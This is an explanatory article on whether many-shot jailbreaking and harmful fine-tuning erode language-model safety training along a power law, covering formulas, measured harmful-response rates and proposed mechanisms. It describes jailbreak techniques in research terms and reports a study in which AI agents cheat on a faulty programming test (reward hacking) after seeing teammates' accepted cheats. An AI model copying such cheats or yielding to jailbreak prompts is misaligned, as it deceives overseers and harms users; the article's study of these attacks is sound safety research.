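# Power laws in the erosion of safety training by many-shot prompting and fine-tuning

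## What would it mean for safety training to erode by a power law?

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. A user can weaken its effect by filling a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and someone with access to the model can do so by training it further on a small dataset. Researchers have found that as the number of examples in the prompt grows, a measure of the model's resistance falls along a smooth curve close to a power law. With further training, a handful of examples can be enough to weaken that resistance, and researchers have proposed several formulas for how much it weakens. A reliable formula would let a developer predict how much prompting or further training a model can take before its behaviour changes.

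### How a model learns to refuse

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, divides training into stages. In pretraining, developers train the model on an immense body of text, which gives it broad knowledge and produces a "base model". A base model has learned to continue text, and that goal does not favour refusals over harmful answers. Post-training then refines the model. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own responses, and the training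 process rewards the desirable ones and penalises the others.

Safety training uses both techniques. In the supervised version, developers mix ordinary requests and their answers with harmful requests paired with refusals. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which draws on earlier experiments, making about 5% of the examples refusals is often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. How the refusal works inside the model depends on the method. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three post-training methods on three models with 8 to 9 billion weights. None of the methods produced refusal that was at once spread across many components, harmless to general ability and correctable by small edits.

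Developers have also begun to train models to do more than comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) write in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that training for ChatGPT's models traditionally taught a "refusal boundary", which is brittle when the user's intent is unclear. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced training that aims for the most helpful answer within safety limits. Counting refusals is a poor measure of how often such a model answers safely, because many of its safe answers are no longer refusals.

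Erosion here means the weakening of the model's own safety training. A product such as ChatGPT may also include separate filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, and these can keep working after the model's training has eroded.

### Examples in the prompt, and changes to the weights

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, a model given a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next English word without being told to. Many-shot prompting supplies tens or hundreds of example exchanges, called "shots". It became practical when context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million during 2023. If the shots show an assistant complying with harmful requests, the technique is called many-shot jailbreaking.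 *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reports that its effectiveness follows a power law up to hundreds of shots. The effect lasts only while the shots are in the prompt, so a new conversation starts with the model's original refusals intact.

Fine-tuning leaves a lasting change in the model's weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe it as finding an adjustment to the weights, Δθ, that minimises the sum of −log p(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ) over the training examples, where θ is the weights of the safety-trained model. Minimising this sum raises the probability of the answers in the dataset. Supervised safety training minimises the same quantity, with refusals as the answers. The same procedure can therefore remove refusals when the data change, and Qi and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples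 to do so in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even data with no harmful content can weaken safety training, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that as few as 100 such examples can be enough.

Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model by uploading a dataset, without seeing the weights.

The number of examples, n, has a clear meaning in a prompt, where the model reads each example once. In fine-tuning, the model can train on the same examples once or many times, and each pass can adjust its weights by a little or a lot. A power law in n alone therefore applies to fine-tuning only if the number of passes and the size of the adjustments are held fixed.

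### Two measures of resistance

The most direct measure is the harmful response rate, the share of sampled answers that a grader, usually another language model, judges harmful. Anil and colleagues gave Claude 2.0 about a dozen hand-labelled examples and asked it to separate refusals from potentially harmful answers. It agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test cases. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only those that scored 5. Rates from different papers may therefore differ because their graders differ. Developers also track how often a model refuses benign requests, since a model that refused everything would have a harmful response rate of zero. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports both harmless responses to harmful requests and refusals of benign ones.

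Sampling works badly when harmful answers are rare. If a behaviour occurs much less than once in n samples, a test of n samples will almost always find none. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that such a test cannot distinguish a probability of one in 10 billion from a far smaller one. A model could therefore lose most of its resistance before the test detected any harmful answers.

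For this reason most of the work on power laws uses negative log-likelihood, or NLL. The experimenter takes one particular harmful answer, written beforehand, and reads off the probability that the model gives it. NLL is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 1 has an NLL of 0, a probability of one half has 0.69, and a probability of one in a thousand has 6.9, so a lower NLL means a more likely answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

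NLL(answer) = −log p(token 1) − log p(token 2) − … − log p(last token)

Anil and colleagues averaged this sum over many questions. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) divides the sum by the number of tokens, which gives much smaller values. The measurement requires no sampling and detects changes no matter how unlikely the answer is.

The NLL of a harmful answer can fall a long way while the model refuses as often as before. Suppose a harmful answer has 101 tokens. The first commits the model to complying and has a probability of 0.001, because the model nearly always opens with a refusal. The other 100 have a probability of 0.05 each. The NLL is 6.9 + 299.6, or about 306.5. Now suppose the model picks up the style of the answer from examples in the prompt, so that the probability of each later token rises to 0.10 while that of the first stays at 0.001. The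 NLL drops to 237.2. The answer is now about 10^30 times more likely, but the model still opens with a refusal 999 times in 1,000, so its harmful response rate is still 0.1%.

The summed NLL can also barely change when the harmful response rate, which matters most to a user, changes a lot. If the first token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.5 and the other tokens' probabilities stay the same, the harmful response rate rises from 0.1% to 50%, but the NLL falls by only 6.2, from 237.2 to 231.0.

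Real measurements show a similar gap between NLL and the rate of harmful answers. For full-length harmful answers, Anil and colleagues recorded NLLs of roughly 400 to 560, which fell as they added shots. But for requests about deception, the rate of harmful answers stayed at 0.39%, or about one in 256, with one, two and four shots. Ackerman and Panickssery call NLL a "proxy" for the chance of misbehaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that the probability of one specific output takes a single pass through the model to compute, but may not reflect how often the model gives useful harmful instructions. Repeated sampling gives a better estimate of that frequency but takes far more computation. The gap is narrower when the answer is a bare yes or no, because there is little style to learn.

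### The formula and its constants

The law that Anil and colleagues fitted has three constants:

NLL(n) = C · n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots, and K is the floor that the curve approaches as n grows. The probability of the answer levels off near e^(−K), which is 100% if K is 0 and about 5% if K is 3. For long answers the floor should be well above zero, because even a fully compliant model would spread its probability over many possible wordings.

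C is the starting level, the height of the curve above its floor after one shot, because n^(−α) equals 1 at n = 1. The papers call C the intercept and often treat it as the resistance with no shots. That reading is convenient, but the formula has no finite value at n = 0.

The exponent α sets how fast the curve falls. Each doubling of n multiplies the curve's height above the floor by 2^(−α), whether n goes from 1 to 2 or from 500 to 1,000.

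If C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the formula becomes 8 divided by the square root of n, so every fourfold increase in shots halves the NLL. The table compares this power law with an exponential decay that gives the same NLL at one shot and at four.

| Shots (n) | NLL, power law | Probability of the answer, power law | NLL, exponential decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% | 4 |
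| 16 | 2 | 14% | 0.25 |
| 64 | 1 | 37% | 0.000004 |

The exponential halves with every three added shots and is soon indistinguishable from zero, while the power law halves each time the number of shots quadruples, so it keeps falling but each halving takes more shots than the last.

The constants C and α have very different effects on how many shots it takes to lower the NLL to a given level. In the example, the NLL reaches 1 at 64 shots. Doubling C to 16 raises that number to 256, while halving α to 0.25 raises it to 4,096.

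When K = 0, taking logarithms of both sides gives log NLL = log C − α log n. This is the equation of a straight line, so the points 8, 4, 2 and 1 are evenly spaced along a line of slope −0.5 on a log-log plot, which has logarithmic scales on both axes. An exponential bends downwards on the same plot and is straight only when the horizontal axis is linear. A floor above zero bends the power law the other way and flattens it to the right.

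With K = 1, the four values become 9, 5, 3 and 2, which bend so slightly that they still look close to a line. Someone who drew a straight line through the first and last of them would get an exponent of 0.36 instead of 0.5, and would predict an NLL of 0.44 at 4,096 shots when the true value would be 1.125. Those NLLs correspond to probabilities of 64% and 32%.

A model whose NLL follows a power law can also show an S-shaped curve in the probability of its answer, which stays flat at first, changes quickly in the middle and flattens again near its limit. The two curves would be rivals if both were meant to describe the NLL. If the NLL in the example keeps to its power law, the answer's probability climbs from 0.03% at one shot to 14% at 16, 61% at 256 and 88% at 4,096, which traces an S when plotted against the logarithm of n. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning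 and Activation Steering* (2025) likewise derives an S-shaped curve for in-context behaviour from log-probabilities that scale as a power law. The model's behaviour can therefore change fairly suddenly while its NLL changes smoothly.

### Four tests of a usable law

A curve that passes near its data points describes them, but it would have to meet four tests before a developer could plan by it as a law.

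1. Its form beats rival forms. Several other curves can pass for a power law over a limited range, as *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) warns, and shots from 1 to 64 span less than two factors of ten. The standard advice in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) is to check first whether a power law is plausible at all, and then to compare its fit with that of the alternatives. Both works deal with frequency distributions, but the caution carries over. For in-context learning there is a ready competitor, a curve that *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) derives from repeated use of Bayes' theorem.

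2. Its constants can be known before the failure occurs. A developer would need to estimate C, α and K from short prompts or light fine-tuning, while the model still refuses. Jones and colleagues set themselves a comparable task for rare failures: to forecast from 100 failed jailbreaks whether any of 100,000 similar ones would succeed.

3. It holds for new ranges, models and behaviours. The mildest version of this test is extrapolation, the use of a fitted curve beyond the values of n that went into the fit. Harder versions ask whether an exponent measured on insults also applies to deception, or whether one measured on a small model applies to a large one.

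4. It survives deliberate changes to the system. Developers add safety training, rewrite prompts and install filters, often in response to the very failures that the curve describes, and attackers adapt in turn. The constants may move under such changes, provided that the developer can tell beforehand which ones will move and by how much. If every intervention calls for a fresh fit, the old curve offers no guidance on which intervention to choose.

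## How does a model's resistance change as harmful examples are added to the prompt?

The power law for many-shot prompting comes from experiments that Anil and colleagues ran on models released in 2023. As they added harmful examples to a prompt, the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful answers fell smoothly, while the harmful response rate stayed near zero at first and then rose steeply. They fitted the power law to the NLL and gave no formula for the response rate. Later work on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with public weights, found the same kind of decline in NLL. No such fit is known for a frontier model released in 2025 or 2026.

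### How the experiments worked

Each prompt was a series of shots followed by the test question. A "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but has had no safety training, wrote most of the example answers. Anil and colleagues used up to 256 shots, and their longest prompts were nearly 70,000 tokens long.

The experiments used three sets of questions. The malicious-use set contains requests that break AI companies' usage policies, in four categories: violence and hate, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. The personality set contains yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The insult set contains 568 harmless questions, and its shots show an assistant insulting the user.

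The study gave only the personality questions to all five models (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B). Most of the other results are for Claude 2.0 alone. The evidence that the power law holds across developers therefore comes from yes-or-no answers, which are much simpler than a page of harmful instructions.

The NLL curves look so smooth partly because of how they were measured. A single pass through a prompt with 64 answers yields 64 NLLs, each for an answer that follows a different number of shots. The experimenters slid along a list of questions and answers, so they measured largely the same answers at every value of n. This removed much of the noise that fresh samples would have added. They also averaged over many questions, so the curve could be smooth even if the NLL for any one question fell in jumps.

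### The fall in NLL

Anil and colleagues report that the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) followed C · n^(−α) + K on all three sets. The trend was clearest for yes-or-no answers because their NLLs spanned several orders of magnitude. For all five models, the curve became a straight line on a log-log plot once the prompt contained enough shots.

The qualification "enough shots" matters, since the ordinary power law describes the first few shots less well. An appendix to the paper offers a "bounded" power law that also covers them:

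NLL(n) = C · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

The new constant n_c marks roughly where the steady decline begins. If n_c is 10 and α is 1, the first shot lowers the curve's height above the floor by only 9%, and it takes ten shots to halve that height. From 100 shots to 200, the height nearly halves again, much as it would under an ordinary power law with the same exponent. The bounded version also has a finite value at zero shots, C + K, while the ordinary one does not. It closely matched the psychopathy results for models of several sizes, although Anil and colleagues acknowledge that it may fit better only because it has an extra constant.

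The exact shape of the curve is harder to establish for full-length answers. The NLLs of about 400 to 560 for malicious requests came from prompts with 1 to 64 shots. If a single curve fell from 560 to 400 over that range, a power law with no floor would pass through 473 at eight shots, while a curve that fell by the same amount with every doubling of shots would pass through 480. These values differ by only 1.4%, and the paper gives no error bars. Anil and colleagues defend leaving them out by arguing that the same trend on many datasets is more valuable than a precise result on one. That argument is reasonable for showing a general pattern of decline, but it leaves open whether a power law describes long answers better than other curves do.

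The exponents were similar across the four categories of malicious request. If this were true of other categories too, a developer could measure the exponent for one category and use it to estimate another's.

### The late rise in harmful answers

Claude 2.0's actual answers changed much less smoothly. The table gives the percentage of them that the grader judged harmful in each category of the malicious-use set.

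| Number of shots | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 205 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 3.91 | 13.67 | 28.91 | 39.06 |
| Deception | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.17 | 5.86 | 18.36 | 36.72 | 51.17 | 72.66 |
| Discrimination | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.95 | 8.20 | 33.20 | 64.45 | 67.58 |
| Illegal or regulated goods | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 11.72 | 31.25 | 39.84 | 57.42 |

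Up to eight shots, the model gave almost no harmful answers in any category. The rate of harmful answers rose first for deception, to 5.86% at 16 shots and 18.36% at 32. For violent content, it was still zero at 16 shots and 3.91% at 32. By 205 shots, more than half of the answers were harmful in every category except violence and hate.

Every figure in the table is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that each is based on 256 answers. A count of zero in 256 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. Rates near 50% have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The small rise for discrimination between 128 and 205 shots is well within sampling error, so it does not establish that the rate has levelled off. Rates for the other three categories were still rising at the end of the table.

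These rates do not themselves follow a power law. If they did, each doubling of the shots would multiply the rate by the same factor, but for deception the factor fell from 5.0 between 8 and 16 shots to 3.1, 2.0 and 1.4 over the next three doublings. The negative logarithms of the rates, which are on the same kind of scale as NLL, do not fit a power law well either. For discrimination, the negative logarithm fell by 36% between 16 and 32 shots, and then by 56% and 60% over the next two doublings. Under a power law, those percentages would be equal, or would shrink if the law had a floor.

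The rates look like the lower and middle parts of an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of n. A developer who tested this model with only one, two, four and eight shots would have seen almost no effect, but by 64 shots the model was answering a third of deceptive requests.

The number of shots needed to overcome safety training also depends on the behaviour, even within one model. Claude 2.0 gave insulting answers more than half the time after about eight shots, and more than 90% of the time after 256. On the psychopathy questions, all five models gave the harmful answer nearly every time when the prompt held more than about 128 shots.

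### What shifted the curve

Anil and colleagues varied the prompt's format, its topics and the size of the model. Format affected the starting level C. On the insult set, they changed the speaker labels in three ways, and each change moved the curve up or down but had little effect on its exponent. If anything, the unusual labels seemed to make the insults more likely, possibly because safety training had used only the standard labels.

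Measurements of the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process text, support the idea that it quickly adapts to a new format. The experimenters replaced the usual labels with unrelated words. Within the first few shots, the activations for the new words came to resemble those for the original labels. A filter that detects only the standard conversation format would therefore offer limited protection.

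Combining the shots with other jailbreaking techniques had mixed results. One technique, which relies on the wording of the request, raised the harmful response rate at every prompt length. Another, which adds a string of characters found by automated search, greatly lowered the NLL with no shots but had much less effect in long prompts.

Whether the examples weakened resistance to a new kind of request depended on the topics they covered. When the final question concerned deception, examples about discrimination alone did not work, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples about deception. In further tests that left out each category in turn, the omission usually reduced the harmful response rate, but the rate still rose with the number of examples. A varied prompt can thus weaken resistance to kinds of requests it has no examples of. The number of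 examples, n, does not reflect this variety, because it is the same for 100 examples on one topic as for 100 on many.

Anil and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each of several models in the Claude 2.0 family and found that, on many tasks, larger models had a larger exponent α, so they needed fewer shots to reach a given NLL. If the pattern continued, models would become more vulnerable to long prompts as they grew, unless developers found a way to counter it.

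The paper's appendix makes that finding less general. For an older family of models with up to 52 billion weights, it fits results on two harmless tasks with the following formula, in which N is the number of weights:

NLL(n, N) = C · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + D · (1 + N/N_c)^(−β)

The first term is the bounded power law, with the same exponent α at every model size. The second replaces the floor K and shrinks as the model gets larger. In this formula, size lowers the final level of the NLL but does not change how fast the shots take effect. The formula fitted tests of truthfulness and school mathematics, but not the psychopathy questions. Whether a larger model has a larger exponent therefore seems to depend on the task.

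### Harmless tasks and a second benchmark

The same pattern appears when the examples are harmless. Anil and colleagues tested six ordinary tasks, covering logical reasoning, common sense, trivia and fact-checking. On each, the NLL of the target answers fell along an approximate power law as the number of examples grew. They used Anthropic's base model for Claude 2.0, which had no safety training. The pattern is therefore not specific to the breakdown of refusals, and in-context learning in general is a likely cause.

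A separate part of the team then repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks. On 200 harmful behaviours, with GPT-4 as the grader, 128-shot prompts succeeded against Claude 2.0 in 31% of cases, compared with 2% for the best other technique in HarmBench's published results for that model. Combining many-shot prompting with other techniques raised the success rate to around 40%. The attack also worked better when the examples came from the same category as the final question, especially in shorter prompts.

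This replication confirms that harmful answers become more common as shots are added, and that the effect does not depend on one set of questions or one piece of code. But it measured success rates, so it adds no evidence for the power law in NLL. It also came from the same research group and used the same model.

### Replications on models with public weights

In 2025, Ackerman and Panickssery ran a replication on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 48 shots. Panickssery had also worked on the original paper, so the replication was not fully independent. They used three sets of harmful requests along with the insult set and averaged over 100 final questions at each number of shots. The logarithm of the NLL per token fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of n, in agreement with the earlier power law.

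Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo also judged the model's actual answers. The table shows the percentage they found inappropriate, with a range where the two judges disagreed. The last column is for 48 shots, or 28 in one set where 48 would not fit.

| Test set | No shots | 4 shots | Most shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 5–8% | 4–7% | 44–46% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 1% | 6–7% | 29% |
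| Harmful requests, set 3 | 1–2% | 3% | 21–22% |
| Insults | 2% | 42% | 96–97% |

For insults, each doubling of the number of shots lowered the negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token by at most 3%, but the model went from almost never insulting the user to doing so nearly every time.

The order of the test sets matches the earlier results, with insults appearing after far fewer shots than answers to harmful requests. But a range of 48 shots is too short to rule out other curves.

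The S-shaped curve from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, a function of n^(1−α), also matches measured behaviour. It predicted results for Llama 3.1 8B that were not used to fit it, and the study also tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. In the same experiments, activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activations, shifted the curve so that behaviour changed after more or fewer examples.

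*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a less regular pattern in models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, tested with 50 clearly harmful requests and prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. In many of the tests, the attack success rate peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, declined with more examples, and rose again near the maximum length.

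Kim and colleagues also separated the number of shots from the length of the prompt, which increase together in most many-shot experiments, by filling the same 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples. The success rate depended mainly on the length, and the number of examples changed only the point at which the temporary decline began. On the Llama models, harmless examples worked as well as harmful ones or better, and even meaningless text could weaken resistance. Varied topics gave no consistent advantage over a single topic, contrary to the original study's finding. They suggest that the results may differ because they used public datasets, whereas the original study had a helpful-only model write new examples.

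These results seriously challenge the idea that each harmful example contributes a predictable amount of erosion. They do not refute the power law in NLL, because Kim and colleagues based their findings on success rates. Most of their experiments also included an instruction that encouraged the model to misbehave. With a neutral instruction, the early peak largely disappeared and only the late rise remained. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no post-training, responded more to harmful examples than to harmless ones, as in-context learning would predict. The safety-trained version may therefore lose resistance in long prompts both because it learns from the examples and because its refusals become less reliable as the text gets longer, and a curve in n alone does not separate these two effects.

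### Frontier models of 2025 and 2026

Many-shot prompting remains a problem for newer models. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), which studies both models with public weights and models available only through an API, reports that adding one fixed example of safe behaviour to the end of the prompt substantially reduces the attack's success. The effect of a long prompt thus depends on what comes last as well as on how many harmful examples it contains.

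For recent frontier models, the closest available evidence to a curve of misbehaviour against number of examples concerns a different kind of misbehaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) placed examples of bad advice or false statements in a prompt and then asked harmless questions on other subjects. They counted an answer as misaligned if a grader found it coherent but harmful or misleading. The models had no reason to refuse these questions, so the experiment tested whether a narrow set of bad examples would change their behaviour more broadly.

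In experiments by Afonin and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 24.2% of the time when the prompt included 16 false but mostly innocuous statements, such as common misconceptions. Kimi K2 Thinking did so 3.8% of the time. With no examples, both models gave almost no misaligned answers. As the number of statements increased from 2 to 32, the rate generally rose for both models, more steeply for Gemini, which already gave some misaligned answers after two statements. Afonin and colleagues plot these rates but report no power law or other fitted curve, and they do not measure NLL.

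Their results on model size partly agree with those from 2024. Of nine comparisons between a larger and a smaller model from the same company, five showed a higher rate of misaligned answers in the larger model, one showed a higher rate in the smaller model, and three showed no clear difference. The companies train their models differently, so size may not be the only cause.

Evidence is mixed on whether models resist misleading prompts better when they reason at length before answering. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resisted various attacks better when they used more computation for reasoning, with some important exceptions. Afonin and colleagues found no such benefit. Turning on reasoning raised the rate of misaligned answers from 1.8% to 4.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast and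 from 12.8% to 15.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, though both differences were within the margin of error. It is unknown how reasoning would change the exponent for harmful requests.

None of these studies reports curves like Claude 2.0's for a current frontier model. A developer's own test reports may contain them, but outsiders would often struggle to produce them because some companies do not disclose the token probabilities that NLL requires. Anil and colleagues had to leave out Google DeepMind's models for this reason. The 2024 exponents cannot serve as estimates for current models, because these have different training and much longer context windows.

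### When one example is enough

In some settings, a single example changes a model's behaviour almost completely. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, and the instructions forbade the agents to cheat by writing code specifically to pass it. Before submitting, some agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

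One experiment varied the number of cheating submissions that the record showed as accepted, from zero to three, with 78 agents for each combination of number and model. The table shows the share of agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheats | 1 accepted cheat | 3 accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

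The first example accounted for most of the change in all three models. By contrast, four examples had almost no effect on Claude 2.0's answers to malicious requests. Vaid compared the conditions statistically but did not fit a curve relating the change to the number of examples. The data could not have tested a power law, because the formula is undefined at zero examples. That leaves three points, which are too few to reveal a bad fit when the formula has three constants.

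Besides a pattern to imitate, the examples gave the agents a working way to pass a test that honest code could not pass, and the word "accepted" suggested that the cheat was allowed. In another experiment, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68% when they saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Even without any cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when they were told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 cheated when they had an empty record and were not told this. The effect of an example can therefore depend heavily on a few words around it.

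Counterexamples also worked quickly. When the record showed one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced that to 12, and a second to 2. Warnings were much less effective after the system had accepted the cheat.

The response also varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid suggests differences in training may explain part of the gap. The experiment tested cheating on a programming task, so it does not show how Opus 5.5 would respond to hundreds of examples of compliance with harmful requests.

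## Why might the curve be a power law?

Researchers have worked out three mathematical explanations for the power law in many-shot prompting, but none yet fully accounts for the measured curves. Anil and colleagues describe a simplified attention mechanism that gives a power law, but only with an exponent of 1. A Bayesian account, which treats each shot as evidence about the task, gives exponential decay in its simplest form. The third explanation is that each prompt may follow an exponential, while the average over easy and hard prompts follows a power law. This explanation has the best evidence, but that evidence comes from repeated attempts at the same request, with no shots added.

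The two explanations lead to different predictions. A new set of questions can change the exponent if averaging produces it, but the exponent should stay the same if it comes from a mechanism inside the model.

### An attention head that averages the shots

A language model uses attention to combine information from different places in its text. Each attention head gives every earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent those tokens. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues analyse a toy model in which a single head carries everything that the model picks up from the shots:

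1. Early layers gather the content of each shot into the shot's last token.
2. In a middle layer, the head gives equal weight to the last token of every shot, so it outputs the average of n vectors.
3. Later layers combine that average with the final question and produce an answer.

This picture simplifies earlier findings about prompts with around ten shots. It also covers induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, as a special case.

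Suppose each shot contributes a single number, v₁, v₂ and so on, and the head outputs their average, h. If the shots are random draws from a large pool, h approaches the pool's mean, v, as the number of shots, n, grows. By the central limit theorem, the typical distance between h and v shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many shots halve it.

The probability of a harmful answer is some smooth function of the average, f(h). Close to v, a Taylor expansion approximates this function by a constant, a slope and a curvature:

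f(h) ≈ f(v) + f′(v) · (h − v) + ½ f″(v) · (h − v)²

Now average over all the ways of drawing the shots. The slope term vanishes, because h falls above v as much as below it. The curvature term remains, because a square is never negative. The average of (h − v)² is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single shot's contribution. The result is

average of f(h) ≈ f(v) + σ² f″(v) / 2n

The probability therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1. Each doubling of the shots halves the remaining distance.

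For example, suppose each shot contributes 0 or 2 with equal chance, so that v and σ² are both 1. Suppose also that the probability of a harmful answer is a parabola in the average contribution, equal to 0.4 at 0, 0.8 at 1 and 0.6 at 2. The expected probability is then exactly 0.8 − 0.3/n, which is 0.5 with one shot, 0.65 with two, 0.77 with ten and 0.797 with 100. Since the limit of 0.8 is above zero, a small change in the probability causes a proportional change in the NLL. For large n, the NLL is therefore close to 0.223 + 0.375/n, so it approaches a floor of 0.223 with the same exponent of 1.

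The derivation does not show whether more shots make a harmful answer more likely. That probability rises towards its limit only if f″ is negative, and the toy model does not guarantee this.

Anil and colleagues identify another source of the same exponent. The text given to a model begins with a special token, which always gets some of the head's attention and so dilutes the effect of the shots. If this start token gets c times as much attention as one shot, its share of the total with n shots is c/(n + c), which shrinks as shots are added. This share equals (1 + n/c)^(−1), which is the bounded power law from the same paper with an exponent of 1 and c in place of n_c. The constant n_c would then measure how much attention the start token gets relative to one shot.

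### An exponent of 1 and the flatter measured curves

An exponent of 1 looks far too large for full-length answers. In the Llama 3.1 8B replication, each doubling of the shots lowered the NLL per token for insults by at most 3%. Without a floor, the toy model's exponent of 1 would give a 50% drop, while a 3% drop corresponds to an exponent of about 0.04.

The floor K complicates this comparison. On a log-log plot, the slope of the curve at any point is

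apparent exponent = α × (NLL − K) / NLL

The exponent read off the plot is the true exponent multiplied by the share of the NLL above the floor. If the floor makes up nine tenths of a long answer's NLL, a true exponent of 1 appears as 0.1.

The malicious-use questions show how much freedom this leaves. Each row of the table is a power law that passes through both points of the earlier example, an NLL of 560 at one shot and 400 at 64 shots.

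| Floor (K) | Exponent (α) | NLL at 8 shots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 473 |
| 300 | 0.23 | 461 |
| 380 | 0.53 | 440 |
| 397.5 | 1.00 | 418 |

The end points alone fit any exponent from 0.08 to 1, but the middle of the curve is more informative. With an exponent of 1, nearly nine tenths of the fall would occur by eight shots, and the curve would bend sharply on a log-log plot. Ackerman and Panickssery found a roughly straight line on Llama 3.1 8B, which is evidence against an exponent of 1 for that model. Neighbouring rows of the table are harder to tell apart, because they differ by only 3% to 5% at eight shots.

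For the yes-or-no questions, by contrast, exponents near 1 or even above it are possible. Their NLLs can fall close to zero, so the floor matters less, and the plots span at least four orders of magnitude. An exponent of 1 would lower the NLL by a factor of 128 between 1 and 128 shots, which fits within that range.

The toy model is less able to explain why exponents differ. Anil and colleagues found larger exponents in larger models on many tasks, whereas the toy model gives 1 for every model and task. Errors in estimating the floor could create some of these differences, since a model with a lower floor would appear to have a larger exponent. The Taylor expansion also holds only when h is already close to v, so it describes only the last part of the approach to the limit. The earlier part, where the model moves from almost never complying to complying often, matters more in practice. Anil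 and colleagues left it to future work to test whether real models behave like the toy one.

### Shots as evidence about the task

In a Bayesian account, the model starts each prompt with some weight on each possible task, and every example shifts those weights. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* turns this idea into a formula that gives each task a prior weight and, after every example, applies Bayes' theorem by multiplying the task's weight by the probability of the example under that task.

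The case of two tasks is enough to show the shape. Call the tasks "comply" and "refuse", with prior weights ρ and 1 − ρ. A compliant example has probability p under the first task and a smaller probability q under the second. After n compliant examples, Bayes' theorem gives

odds of "comply" = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (p/q)^n

Every example multiplies the odds by the same factor, p/q, so the odds grow exponentially with n. In logarithms, each example adds the same amount of evidence:

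log odds = log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) + n · log(p/q)

To get the probability that the next example is also compliant, average p and q using the current weights of the two tasks:

P(next) = [ρ p^(n+1) + (1 − ρ) q^(n+1)] / [ρ p^n + (1 − ρ) q^n]

If "comply" starts with a weight of one in a thousand, p is 0.9, and q is 0.3, then each example triples the odds.

| Shots (n) | Weight on "comply" | P(next) | NLL above its floor |
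|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 30% | 1.10 |
| 4 | 7.5% | 35% | 0.96 |
| 6 | 42% | 55% | 0.49 |
| 8 | 87% | 82% | 0.092 |
| 10 | 98% | 89.0% | 0.011 |
| 12 | 99.8% | 89.9% | 0.0013 |

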